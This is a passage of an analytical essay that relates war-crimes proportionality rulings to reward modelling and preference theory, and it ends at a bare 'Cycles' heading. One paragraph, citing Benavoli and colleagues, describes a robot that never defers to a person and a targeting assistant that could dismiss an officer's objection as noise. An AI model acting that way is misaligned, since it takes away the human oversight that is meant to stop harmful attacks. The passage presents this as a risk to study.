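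In 2024 the ICC issued four warrants that include this crime, all for Russian missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network in 2022 and 2023. The March warrants name Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded its Black Sea Fleet. The June warrants name Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were aimed at civilian objects. As a fallback, they also found reasonable grounds to believe that if some of the installations were military targets, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. The November 2024 warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, don't include this crime. The allegation about attacks in those warrants is that the two men were responsible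 for directing attacks at civilians.

The ICC had not issued a judgment on this charge by the end of 2025. It doesn't hold trials in a defendant's absence, so none of the Russian warrants can lead to a judgment without an arrest.

### What judges do instead of measuring

Courts can use the reasonable commander standard to judge a decision without stating an exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage. The standard can mean two things when reasonable commanders disagree. A court might ask what a typical commander would have decided, which gives one answer in each case, or whether any reasonable commander could have approved the attack. Barak took the second approach. He wrote that the question was whether a reasonable commander was permitted to make the decision, not what he as a judge would have decided. In his account, proportionality leaves a zone of acceptable decisions,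 and the court checks whether the commander's decision falls within it.

This closely resembles the set of admissible exchange rates described earlier. Suppose again that every rate from 2 to 4 deaths per point of advantage is admissible, and that an attack has an advantage score of 5. The strictest admissible rate allows 10 deaths and the most permissive allows 20. A court that enforces only the limits of this range will intervene above 20 expected deaths, so it will allow an attack expected to cause 18, even though that attack is excessive under most of the admissible rates.

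An army could exploit this by approving a long series of attacks that each stay just inside the zone. In the 2000 *Kupreškić* judgment, ICTY trial judges suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might together violate the law. The ICTY committee resisted this idea, saying that lawful attacks can't become a crime merely because there are many of them.

Judges can also review the army's procedure, asking whether it checked the target, warned civilians, considered a smaller weapon and investigated afterwards. They can answer these questions without comparing lives with military advantage, and three of Barak's four conditions for targeted killing are of this kind. But a staff can follow the procedure and still violate the proportionality rule, for example if it verifies every fact and then accepts 50 civilian deaths for a minor target.

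Judges also compare alternatives, which brings them closer to actual weighing. In 2004 Israel's Supreme Court reviewed about 40 kilometres of the planned separation barrier near Jerusalem. It accepted the military commander's view that his route gave more security than an alternative proposed by retired officers. But it found that the extra security was too small to justify the extra harm to Palestinian farmers, and it struck down about 30 kilometres of the route. The judges compared only the differences between the two routes, as a judge would in choosing between attacks A and B, so they never had to say what security was worth in total.

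### Why there are so few convictions

One possible explanation for the scarcity of convictions is that courts can't weigh incommensurable values. One way to test this is to ask which of these cases might have ended differently if the law had fixed an exchange rate, say 2.5 deaths per point of advantage, with an agreed method for scoring advantage.

A fixed rate would not have changed the outcome for Kunduz, because Klein expected no civilian deaths, and zero is within the limit whatever the rate. The same is true of Korisa if NATO's account is correct. The errors at Djakovica and the Chinese embassy concerned what the target was, and the dispute over Grdelica was about whether the crew could have reacted in time. The Mostar conviction would still have been overturned, because the appeal judges found that an element of the crime was missing. A fixed rate might have changed the outcome for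 the Belgrade television station, and the Gotovina judges would at least have had to say something definite about the shelling aimed at Martić.

So most of these cases failed for other reasons, and the rival explanations account for them better:

- **Secret evidence.** NATO answered the prosecutor's questions about specific incidents only in general terms, and the Gotovina trial judges never received some of the Croatian artillery documents that prosecutors had asked for. Without such records a court may not know what advantage the attacker expected.
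- **The ban on hindsight.** After the Second World War, a tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of wanton devastation in northern Norway. He may have been wrong to think that military necessity required it, but the judges assessed what he had believed at the time. The Shehadeh commission reasoned in a similar way.
- **Proof of intent.** The ICTY required intention or recklessness, and mere negligence was not enough. The Rome Statute requires knowledge, which is harder still to prove.
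- **Few prosecutions.** Prosecutors who can show that an army aimed at civilians don't need to prove that the harm was excessive. In the Galić case they took that route, and they won.

The barrier case also counts against the incommensurability explanation. The judges weighed security against farmland and ruled against the army, even though the two lack a common unit, just as military advantage and lives do. They had a detailed map, a rival plan and the commander's own explanation, and they didn't have to find anyone guilty.

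Still, incommensurability probably has an indirect effect. It was part of the German prosecutor's reason for intervening only against obvious excess, and it gives drafters of criminal law a reason to use words like "clearly". The cases discussed here may also understate its role, because prosecutors who expect to lose an argument about weighing will choose other charges or not open a case, and their reason will not appear in any judgment.

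### Verdicts as training data

These decisions provide very few labels for a reward model, and most of the outcomes mean something other than "proportionate" or "excessive":

| Attack | Outcome | What it shows about the weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Television station, Belgrade | No investigation | Not clearly excessive, if the station was part of the military network |
| Places linked to Martić, Knin | Excessive at trial, left open on appeal | A disputed "excessive" |
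| Old Bridge, Mostar | Excessive at trial, reversed on another ground | A disputed "excessive" |
| Football match, Dobrinja | Excessive even if aimed at soldiers | A clear "excessive" |
| Shehadeh's house, Gaza | Excessive only in hindsight | Depends on whether the label uses expected or actual deaths |
| Fuel tankers, Kunduz | Investigation dropped | Nothing, apart from the prosecutor's hypothetical |

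Training a reward model usually takes thousands of comparisons. A finding that an attack was excessive can become a comparison in which "refrain" beats "attack", but an acquittal can't become the reverse. A judge who thinks it 70% likely that an attack was excessive must acquit, because 70% falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Recording her verdict as "attack beats refrain" would contradict her opinion.

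The error could be large. Suppose that 40 of 100 attacks were excessive and that courts convicted in 5 of those cases. If a developer labels the other 95 attacks as lawful, 35 excessive attacks will be mislabeled. Since convictions come mainly from the most extreme cases, the model would learn to treat harm as excessive only at the level where courts convict.

The inputs may also be incomplete, since a published judgment may contain a detailed description of the deaths but almost nothing about the expected advantage, because the army kept its assessment secret. The decisions about procedure are more complete and could help train a model to check whether a planner verified the target and considered alternatives, but that model would not learn how to weigh harm against advantage.

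The most usable labels may be the hypothetical cases that judges and prosecutors add to their reasoning. The Dobrinja judges assumed that the gunners knew about the crowd, the German prosecutor assumed that Klein expected several dozen deaths, and Barak imagined a sniper on a porch. Each time, they fixed the facts and then gave a verdict on the weighing alone, as a well-designed survey would ask experts to do. But only a handful of these cases exist, and most use facts that make the answer easy.

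## What a single number can and cannot represent

Courts and surveys have produced few usable labels for a reward model. But suppose a developer had all the labels she could want: the experts' verdict on every attack and their answer to every comparison, including "I can't rank these". One score per attack could represent those judgments in three different senses:

1. It reproduces the verdicts if a cut-off separates the attacks that the experts call excessive from the rest.
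2. It respects the rankings if the better attack always has the higher score, and equally good attacks have equal scores.
3. It recovers the unranked pairs if someone who sees only the scores can tell which pairs the experts declined to rank.

A single number can always reproduce the verdicts, and under mild conditions it can preserve the rankings. It can't show which pairs are unranked, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

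The invented attacks from earlier show this. Attack A has 4 expected deaths and an advantage score of 2, B has 12 and 5, and C has 12 and 2. Adding a plus sign to an attack's letter means one fewer expected death.

### Reproducing the verdicts

The developer can give 1 to every attack the experts accept and 0 to every attack they call excessive, with a cut-off at 0.5. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the same method works for behaviour. To make an agent follow a policy that fixes one action for each situation, the developer need only give a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other.

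A score that copies the experts' verdicts will always match them, but it cannot rank attacks that received the same verdict. If the experts accept both A and A+, both score 1, even though A+ offers the same advantage as A with one fewer expected death.

### Respecting the rankings

In economics, a score that respects every ranking is a Richter–Peleg utility, named after papers by Richter in 1966 and Peleg in 1970. The definition doesn't constrain unranked pairs, so either option in such a pair can have the higher score.

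*Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which such a score exists. For a finite list of options, the only requirement is that the judgments contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. A committee can violate this requirement even if each member is consistent. Suppose one officer ranks three attacks X, Y, Z from best to worst, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and no score can match all three preferences.

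A single score can represent a ranking of infinitely many options only if the ranking meets a further condition. That condition can fail if protecting civilian life always takes priority and military advantage only breaks ties. Suppose expected deaths and advantage can both take any value on a continuous scale. At each level of expected deaths, the attack with the most advantage must score higher than the attack with the least, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different levels of deaths can't overlap, because an attack with fewer expected deaths must always score higher. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains, but there are more levels of deaths than there are fractions, so no such score exists. The ranking is complete, so unranked options don't cause this failure. An army is unlikely to face the problem, because rounding expected deaths to one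 decimal place removes it.

An option with the highest Richter–Peleg score is never worse than another available option, because the better one would have scored higher. But options with lower scores can be just as defensible, and the scores don't show this. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2021), in *Representing preorders with injective monotones*, illustrate the problem with uncertainty. One probability distribution is more spread out than another if its largest probability is smaller, the sum of its two largest is smaller, and so on, with ties allowed along the way. Neither (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) nor (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is more spread out than the other, because the first has the larger top probability but the second has the larger sum of the top two, 0.9 against 0.8. Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is always higher when one distribution is more spread out than another, but it also puts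 the first of these two slightly ahead, at 1.37 bits to 1.36. Someone who saw only the entropies would think the first was more spread out.

### Completeness and how to drop it

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides more than a Richter–Peleg utility. In the version that Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out, a person's preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms if and only if some utility function has a higher expected value for exactly the gambles the person prefers. The axioms are:

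- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, one is better or the person is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

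Because the theorem holds in both directions, a person with unranked options cannot have such a utility function. Assigning those options equal utility would represent indifference, which Bowling and colleagues distinguish from having no preference at all. A person can be equally satisfied with an apple and a banana, but might have no preference between justice and mercy.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness themselves. They conceded in their 1944 book that a person may not always be able to decide between two alternatives. They thought a theory without the axiom would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop one. *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) takes their concession as its starting point.

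Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory but drops completeness, an axiom he found hard to accept even for ideally rational people. He looked for a single function that gives better gambles higher expected values and equally good gambles the same expected value. This is a Richter–Peleg utility for gambles, and as Dubra and colleagues point out, one cannot recover the original preferences from it. Majumdar and Sen had made a similar complaint about Richter–Peleg utilities in 1976, noting that two options with the same score may be equally good or unranked.

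Suppose the developer avoids this ambiguity by declaring that equal scores always mean "unranked". If A and A+ are both unranked against B, all three must have the same score, even though A+ is better than A. This is the small-improvement argument applied to numbers. Ties can still work for one set of options at a time. Gorno and Monteiro prove that, for any one set, some score gives the highest value to exactly those options that no other option in the set beats. If the only options are A, B and C, a score that ties A and B above C works. A different set, such as A+ and B, may need a different score.

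A number can also store information in its digits. The developer could write A as 0402 and B as 1205, using the first two digits for deaths and the last two for advantage, and a program could recover both facts and leave the pair unranked. But a larger number would no longer mean a better attack, and a policy trained to maximise it would choose the deadliest attacks. The limits described here apply to scores that are compared by size, as in reinforcement learning.

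### Treating close scores as unranked

A more natural repair is to treat close scores as unranked. The developer picks a margin t and counts one attack as better than another only if its score is higher by more than t. The psychologist Duncan Luce introduced orderings of this kind, called semiorders, in 1956 to model people who can't perceive small differences.

The margin can handle one small improvement. If A scores 0, B scores 6 and A+ scores 12, a margin of 10 leaves B unranked against both versions of A, and A+ still beats A. It fails when both attacks have improved versions. Suppose A+ is better than A, B+ is better than B, and the experts can't rank either version of A against either version of B. Write s for the score:

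1. A+ beats A and B+ beats B, so s(A+) − s(A) > t and s(B+) − s(B) > t.
2. Adding these and regrouping gives [s(A+) − s(B)] + [s(B+) − s(A)] > 2t.
3. At least one bracket is therefore larger than t, so the model ranks A+ above B or B+ above A, and the experts ranked neither pair.

No choice of scores or margin avoids this. For example, if A and B both score 10 and their improved versions both score 11, a margin below 1 ranks A+ above B, while a margin of 1 or more leaves A+ unranked against A, as if the saved life made no difference.

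Giving each attack its own margin doesn't help either. In an interval order, as *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) defines it, each option has a lower and an upper value, and one option beats another only if its lower value is above the other's upper value. Suppose A's upper value is at least as high as B's. A+ must beat A, so its lower value is above A's upper value and therefore above B's. The model then ranks A+ above B, a pair that the experts left unranked. If B's upper value is higher, the same happens with B+ and A.

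Mathematicians call this pattern "2+2". *Limits of interval orders and semiorders* (2011) lists it as one of two patterns that no semiorder can contain. The other, "3+1", is a chain of three options that are all unranked against a fourth. For example, A and two successive improvements to it might all be unranked against B. Intervals of different lengths can represent this pattern, but a fixed margin can't.

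The 2+2 pattern can arise from ordinary judgments, such as those of the expert in the earlier survey example who accepts any exchange rate from 2.2 to 3.2 deaths per point of advantage.

### Several utilities instead of one

Dubra and colleagues worked out the vector idea that von Neumann and Morgenstern had left undeveloped. They replace the single utility function with a set U of functions:

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

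Here p and q are gambles, and E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. If p has the higher expected value for one function and q has the higher expected value for another, the gambles are unranked. Dubra and colleagues prove that preferences have a representation of this kind, with continuous functions, exactly when they satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. Preferences no longer need to be complete. The theorem does assume that they are transitive and that the possible outcomes form a compact set, which rules out an unbounded range of outcomes. If one function is enough, it is a familiar utility function.

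For the attacks, each admissible exchange rate supplies one function:

value = rate × advantage − deaths

Refraining has a value of 0 at every rate, so an attack is acceptable at a given rate if its value is at least 0. Suppose that every rate from 2 to 5 is admissible:

| Attack | Value at 2 | Value at 2.4 | Value at 2.67 | Value at 5 | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 6 | At every rate |
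| B | −2 | 0 | 1.33 | 13 | From 2.4 upward |
| C | −8 | −7.2 | −6.67 | −2 | At no rate |

A and B are both better than C at every rate. A is better than B at rates below 2.67 and worse at rates above it, so the two are unranked, even though A is acceptable at every rate and B is not. For example, a judge who uses a rate of 4 accepts both attacks and prefers B.

The developer doesn't need to store a value for every rate between 2 and 5. The value at a rate of 3, for instance, is always two-thirds of the value at 2 plus one-third of the value at 5. If one attack is at least as good as another at both ends of the range, it is at least as good everywhere in between. Two numbers per attack are therefore enough:

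| Attack | Value at 2 | Value at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 |
| A+ | 1 | 7 |
| B | −2 | 13 |
| B+ | −1 | 14 |

A+ beats A on both numbers, and B+ beats B on both. In each of the four cross pairs, one attack is ahead at a rate of 2 and the other at 5. So two numbers represent the pattern that no single score with a margin could. Dubra and colleagues' uniqueness theorem explains why the shorter list is as good as the full one. Two sets of utilities represent the same preferences if they generate the same functions by adding, multiplying by positive numbers, shifting by a constant, and taking limits.

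The two numbers for each attack are its values at rates of 2 and 5, and attacks should be compared at the same rate. A+ has a higher value than A at both rates, 1 against 0 at a rate of 2 and 7 against 6 at a rate of 5. Reading the numbers as ranges of uncertainty would be a mistake, because the ranges overlap and an interval order would therefore leave the attacks unranked. It would also allow A to be valued at 6 and A+ at 1, which nobody could reasonably do because it applies a different rate to each attack.

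The utilities can be curved. Guzmán and colleagues' formula for trading soldiers against civilians had no fixed exchange rate, and a set could contain several functions of that type. Every transitive but incomplete ranking can be represented by a set of functions. Hack and colleagues build such a set by adding, for each option, a function that gives 1 to everything at least as good as that option and 0 to everything else. This can take as many functions as there are options, so it does little more than store the experts' answers. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that the conditions for such representations are "surprisingly weak" except when the set of functions has to be finite.

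Finding the smallest set of utilities is also hard. For a finite ranking, the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note this in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, where they try to learn several utilities from human comparisons.

### Why separate scores for harm and advantage are not enough

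A developer could avoid exchange rates by reporting expected deaths and military advantage as a vector reward. She would then rank one attack above another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. This rule, called Pareto dominance, ranks A above C and A+ above A, and correctly leaves A and B unranked.

However, Pareto dominance can never classify an attack as excessive if the attack brings any advantage. For the attack that kills 200 civilians to destroy an empty truck, refraining is better on deaths and attacking is slightly better on advantage, so the rule ranks neither above the other. The rule also can't classify an attack as acceptable if it is expected to cause any harm, however large the advantage.

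Pareto dominance amounts to admitting every positive exchange rate, including both a thousandth of a death and a thousand deaths per point of advantage. Experts disagree about the rate, but not by that much. Refraining and the five attacks A, A+, B, B+ and C form 15 pairs. Pareto dominance ranks 6 of them, while admitting only rates from 2 to 5 deaths per point ranks 9. The three extra pairs compare refraining with A, A+ and C, so they give a verdict on whether each of those attacks is better than not attacking.

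The more measures a developer uses, the less often one attack in a pair is better on all of them. If deaths, injuries, property damage and advantage are listed separately, and each measure ranks the attacks independently of the others, a random pair has a 1 in 8 chance that one attack is better on all four. With ten measures the chance is about 1 in 500. Listing the measures separately keeps all the information, but someone still has to decide which trade-offs are reasonable.

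### Is scalar reward enough?

Researchers in reinforcement learning have had a similar argument about goals in general. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough*, arguing that reward maximisation can account for intelligence. They held that a scalar reward can accommodate conflicting objectives because it can represent a weighted combination of them.

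Bowling and colleagues show that the hypothesis holds for some goals but not others. They prove that a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about time. The fifth axiom requires that putting the same event before two possible futures scales the preference between them by a discount factor, which may differ from one event to another.

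Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints can break the independence axiom, and a casualty ceiling is one example. Suppose a commander wants as much advantage as possible while keeping expected deaths at 10 or fewer. Attack A has 4 expected deaths and an expected advantage of 2, and attack B has 12 expected deaths and an expected advantage of 5. B exceeds the ceiling, so he prefers A. Now suppose bad weather will cancel either attack half the time, which halves all four figures. Both attacks now meet the ceiling, so he prefers B, which has the greater advantage. No reward function can produce both choices if he maximizes its average over outcomes. One could reply that the ceiling is at fault, because the weather is no reason to prefer the deadlier attack.

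Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the reward hypothesis as the third dogma. They argue that a reward function can encode a goal only if the options it ranks are all comparable and commensurable, and they attribute this limit to the completeness axiom. Completeness does rule out unranked options, but it doesn't by itself require a common scale, since a ranking that always puts civilian life before military advantage is complete. The continuity axiom excludes such a ranking. Abel and colleagues accept the continued use of reward, but they ask researchers to know what they give up by using it and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

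Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, object that a weighted sum can miss the best compromise, because some policies don't rank first under any set of weights. Suppose a fourth attack, F, has 8 expected deaths and an advantage of 3.2. It has fewer deaths than B and more advantage than A, so neither dominates it in the Pareto sense. But F beats A only at rates above 3.33 and beats B only at rates below 2.22, so no single rate makes it the best of the three. The objection applies to weighted sums but not to every scalar, since a curved score could put F first and still respect every ranking.

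Their point about changing values is stronger. If the lawyers rule out rates below 3, B becomes better than A at every remaining rate. An agent that has learned to predict deaths and advantage separately can apply the new range at once, whereas one trained on a single score with a rate of 2.5 built in has to learn a new policy. Vamplew and colleagues accept that learning with several rewards generally takes more computing power.

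*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to the assumption that preferences are complete. It proposes restricting reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. For the many experts who refuse to do so, proportionality is not such a task. The paper's alternatives include utilities that are vectors or intervals. Vectors can represent the attacks here, but simple intervals can't, because of the 2+2 pattern.

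The best defence of scalar reward is that an agent must put some option first in order to act. Even Vamplew and colleagues' agent combines its several rewards into one number before it chooses. An agent that maximises a Richter–Peleg score never selects an attack that is worse than an available alternative, and a careful developer can make the score reproduce a three-way verdict too. She could give an attack 2 points if it is acceptable at every admissible rate, 1 if it is acceptable at some and 0 if at none, and add a fraction between 0 and 1 that rises with the attack's value at a rate of 3.5. The resulting number also respects every ranking that the experts gave.

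This is a good defence of using one number to choose, but a weaker defence of using it to advise. The developer's score puts A above B. If she had used only the value at a rate of 3.5, the score would have put B above A, 5.5 to 3, and still respected every ranking. Hack and colleagues observe that picking one of several undominated options is equivalent to picking a score. Whoever designs the score therefore decides between A and B, and a commander who sees only the result can't tell whether the designer or the experts made that decision.

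## What a reward model learns from forced comparisons

Experts who can't rank two attacks either pick one because the form requires an answer or decline to answer, and refusals are usually left out of the training data. The trained model still scores both attacks, so it may put one above the other without anyone having decided that it should. A developer who writes the scores by hand can at least know that she has ranked one attack above the other.

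### What happens to "I can't rank these"

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential early system that let judges decline to choose. People watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and either picked the better one or answered "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out every pair marked "can't tell".

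The instructions told people to give that answer if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate, and the Atari instructions added that they should avoid it unless they were truly confused. So the answer didn't specifically mean that they couldn't rank the clips. This ambiguity hardly matters for a robot that only has to run to the right, but an expert comparing two attacks might give the answer either because they understand both and can't rank them or because they have misread the scenario.

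Drago and colleagues note that practical methods still don't separate indifference from incomparability, and discard the incomparable pairs. Some datasets don't let annotators mark a pair as incomparable. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two collections of human judgments on chatbot responses. In MultiPref, four annotators per pair choose a response or call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators give each response its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5, so every pair gets a ranking or a tie even if no one has compared the two responses directly. The public release of HelpSteer2 also leaves out the samples on which annotators disagreed most.

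Dropping an unranked pair is more honest than forcing a choice, because it adds no false comparison. But the model can still rank the pair either way, just as the developer could when she designed the score herself. Testing won't reveal this problem if she also drops the unranked pairs from the test data.

Where labels are missing, a reward model's scores may have little to do with the experts' judgments. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "Love" scored highest on one model and "freedom" on another from the same developer. The language models that the reward models were built on helped to explain such differences. The study didn't isolate the effect of missing labels, but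 it shows that reward models built for similar purposes can rank the same answers differently.

### A preference that no expert expressed

Now suppose the experts must choose one option from each pair, and each pair gets the same number of answers. 90% pick A+ over A, while the rest overlook the saved life. The experts split evenly between A and B, and also between A+ and B.

No three scores can match these results. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split between A and B means that their scores are equal, and a 90% preference for A+ over A puts A+ about 2.2 points above A. A+ must then also be about 2.2 points above B, so 90% of experts would pick A+ over B, but only half do.

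Training finds a compromise. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each attack add up to the wins that the attack actually had. For A+ and B this gives two equations:

P(A+ over A) + P(A+ over B) = 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4

P(B over A) + P(B over A+) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

The second equation puts B's score exactly halfway between the other two. If x is the distance from B to either of them, the first equation becomes

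1 / (1 + exp(−2x)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) = 1.4

and x is about 0.58.

| Choice | Experts | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A over B | 50% | 36% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |

The model ranks B above A and A+ above B, although the experts held neither preference. It also represents the only preference they did hold as weaker than it was.

The direction of the invented preference depends on what else the researcher asked, even when the experts' answers about A and B stay the same. If she had used B+ in place of A+, the model would predict that 64% of experts prefer A to B. If she had used both improved versions, with the same 90% and 50% results, the model would give A and B equal scores but predict that 70% of experts prefer A+ to B.

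The poor fit can be used to test the Bradley–Terry model. With 100 independent answers per pair, a mismatch as large as the one in the table would occur less than one time in a million if the model were correct. But the test requires all three comparisons. If nobody is asked to compare A+ with B, the model fits the other two comparisons perfectly and predicts that 90% would pick A+ over B.

A failed test shows that one score per attack, with the same amount of noise in every comparison, can't explain the choices. It doesn't prove that A and B are unranked, because experts with a complete ranking might make few mistakes when two attacks differ only in the number of deaths, and many when they also have to weigh advantage.

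### What an even split can mean

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that choice data are an unreliable guide to values whenever some options are unranked. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may find the cities unranked and pick one arbitrarily, or may start out undecided and form a preference by thinking further. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases, so a model trained on it can't learn which one occurred. Wang adds that model predictions close to 50–50 don't identify a hard choice either, since equally good options and uncertainty produce the same numbers.

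For a group of experts who split evenly on A against B, there are at least four explanations. Further questions can separate some of them:

| Explanation | Experts' choices on A+ against B | One expert asked about A and B twice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are equally good | About 90% pick A+ | May switch |
| Nobody knows the correct exchange rate | Close to even | May switch |
| Experts have different, firm exchange rates | Close to even | Repeats the answer |
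| A and B are unranked | Close to even | May switch, unless a habit decides |

The second column assumes that, unless A and B are equal, one fewer death is too small an improvement to settle the comparison for most experts. Wang holds that choice behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. That is too pessimistic about equality, because the comparison with A+ can show that equality is very unlikely. It seems right about uncertainty, because an expert who is guessing what the correct rate is and one who is picking arbitrarily can give exactly the same answers.

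Wang doubts that adding an "unranked" button would work for the general public, because people would have to distinguish "unranked" from "equal" and "unsure". Wang also thinks that relying on a few trained specialists would be unrepresentative. Distinguishing the three answers is less of a problem for proportionality, where a researcher could train several dozen military lawyers and officers. Representativeness remains a concern, since the choice of experts affects which exchange rates count as reasonable.

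### Rational judges who look inconsistent

Forcing a choice can also make a careful judge look careless. Suppose an expert has good reason to accept every rate from 2 to 4 deaths per point. Each time she has to choose, she settles on a rate in that range, with every rate equally likely, and answers according to it. She always picks A+ over A, but she picks A over B only a third of the time and A+ over B half the time. If someone asks her about A and B twice, there is a 44% chance that her answers differ. There is also a one-in-six chance that her answers to the three questions form a cycle, with A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A.

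Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a general version of this. Their judge has two utility functions and combines them with a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next. The chance that she picks x over y is then approximately

Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) )

Here d₁ and d₂ are x's leads over y on the two utilities, t is the average weight on the first utility, and τ measures how much that weight varies. The numerator is x's lead at the average weight, and the denominator is the noise. Φ, the cumulative normal curve, converts their ratio into a probability.

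The noise depends on the pair being compared. In the previous section, each attack had two utilities, its values at rates of 2 and 5. A+ leads A by 1 on both, so the noise is zero and the judge always picks A+. A leads B by 2 on the first and trails by 7 on the second, so the noise is 9τ and her choice may be close to a coin toss. The usual methods assume that the noise is the same for every pair. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed a 10% chance of a random answer to any question, which is far too low for an expert who finds the options unranked.

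Benavoli and colleagues go a bit too far in concluding that current alignment procedures are flawed from the start because they force such choices. In their own model, enough forced answers would reveal the judge's average weight, which is useful to know. A model that allowed for noise of the right form could also estimate how much her weight varies. But the output of a standard reward model includes neither this variation nor the fact that she would have declined to choose.

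They also identify a risk to human supervision. In the game they study, a robot can act on its own, do nothing, or defer to a person who may stop it. If the robot has no uncertainty about what the person wants and models the person as error-prone, it never gains by deferring. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. When people are forced to choose between options they don't rank, their answers look like mistakes, so a targeting assistant built this way could treat an officer's objection as noise. The danger is greatest when the assistant has no measure of its own uncertainty, which an ordinary reward model does not provide.

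### Pooling judges who disagree

Most training sets combine the answers of many people, and the model's input doesn't identify who gave which answer. Suppose 60% of experts use a rate of 2.2 deaths per point and 40% use 3.5. The first group prefers A to B, and the second prefers B to A. Now add B−, a version of B with one more expected death. Everyone prefers B to B−, but the groups split between A and B− just as they did between A and B.

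If the three pairs get equal numbers of answers, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. It predicts that 58% of experts prefer B to A, although 60% of them chose A. B scores higher because it easily beats B−, an attack that nobody would pick if B were available.

This happens because the model in effect ranks options by their average share of wins against all the others, as the Borda count, an old voting rule, does. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell established this link in 2024. They also found that when a reward model pools people who differ in ways its data don't record, the results can be very different from those of averaging the people's utilities. In the example, the unrecorded difference is the exchange rate.

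Guidelines for annotators don't remove such differences. A guideline might tell them to limit civilian deaths and to value military advantage. Both principles favour the same option when A is compared with C, but they favour different options when A is compared with B, so the annotator has to decide which principle matters more. Buyl and colleagues (2025) study this kind of discretion. Wang correctly objects that such a conflict doesn't show that the options are unranked, because a person can have a clear preference even when the principles conflict. But this doesn't reduce the annotators' influence. If most of them resolve the conflict in favour of fewer deaths, the model learns their exchange rate between deaths and military advantage as though the guideline had set it.

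#### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can detect disagreement between annotators. They counted a pair as contested if annotators picked different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. This definition covered 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2. In samples they examined by hand, they traced most disagreements to factors such as length, level of detail or an unclear request, rather than mistakes.

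They then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs of responses. One model, trained on combined helpfulness scores, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most called a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the average gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

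A reward model could at least reflect disagreement by giving the two responses in a contested pair similar scores. The researchers measured how often a contested pair had a smaller score gap than an uncontested one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was between 44% and 49% for the Bradley–Terry models, and 40% and 49% for two large published reward models. Training on every individual answer instead of the majority answer made the Bradley–Terry models less confident overall, but no better at identifying contested pairs.

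Language models acting as judges had the same problem. Under one widely used prompt, the judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where people disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge favoured complying in 68% of cases and refusing in 18%. A model that has to choose between "attack" and "refrain" could also favour one option, but the chatbot results don't show which.

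These annotators disagreed with one another, but nobody asked whether any of them found a pair impossible to rank. The results therefore show only how reward models handle disagreement between annotators.

#### Cycles

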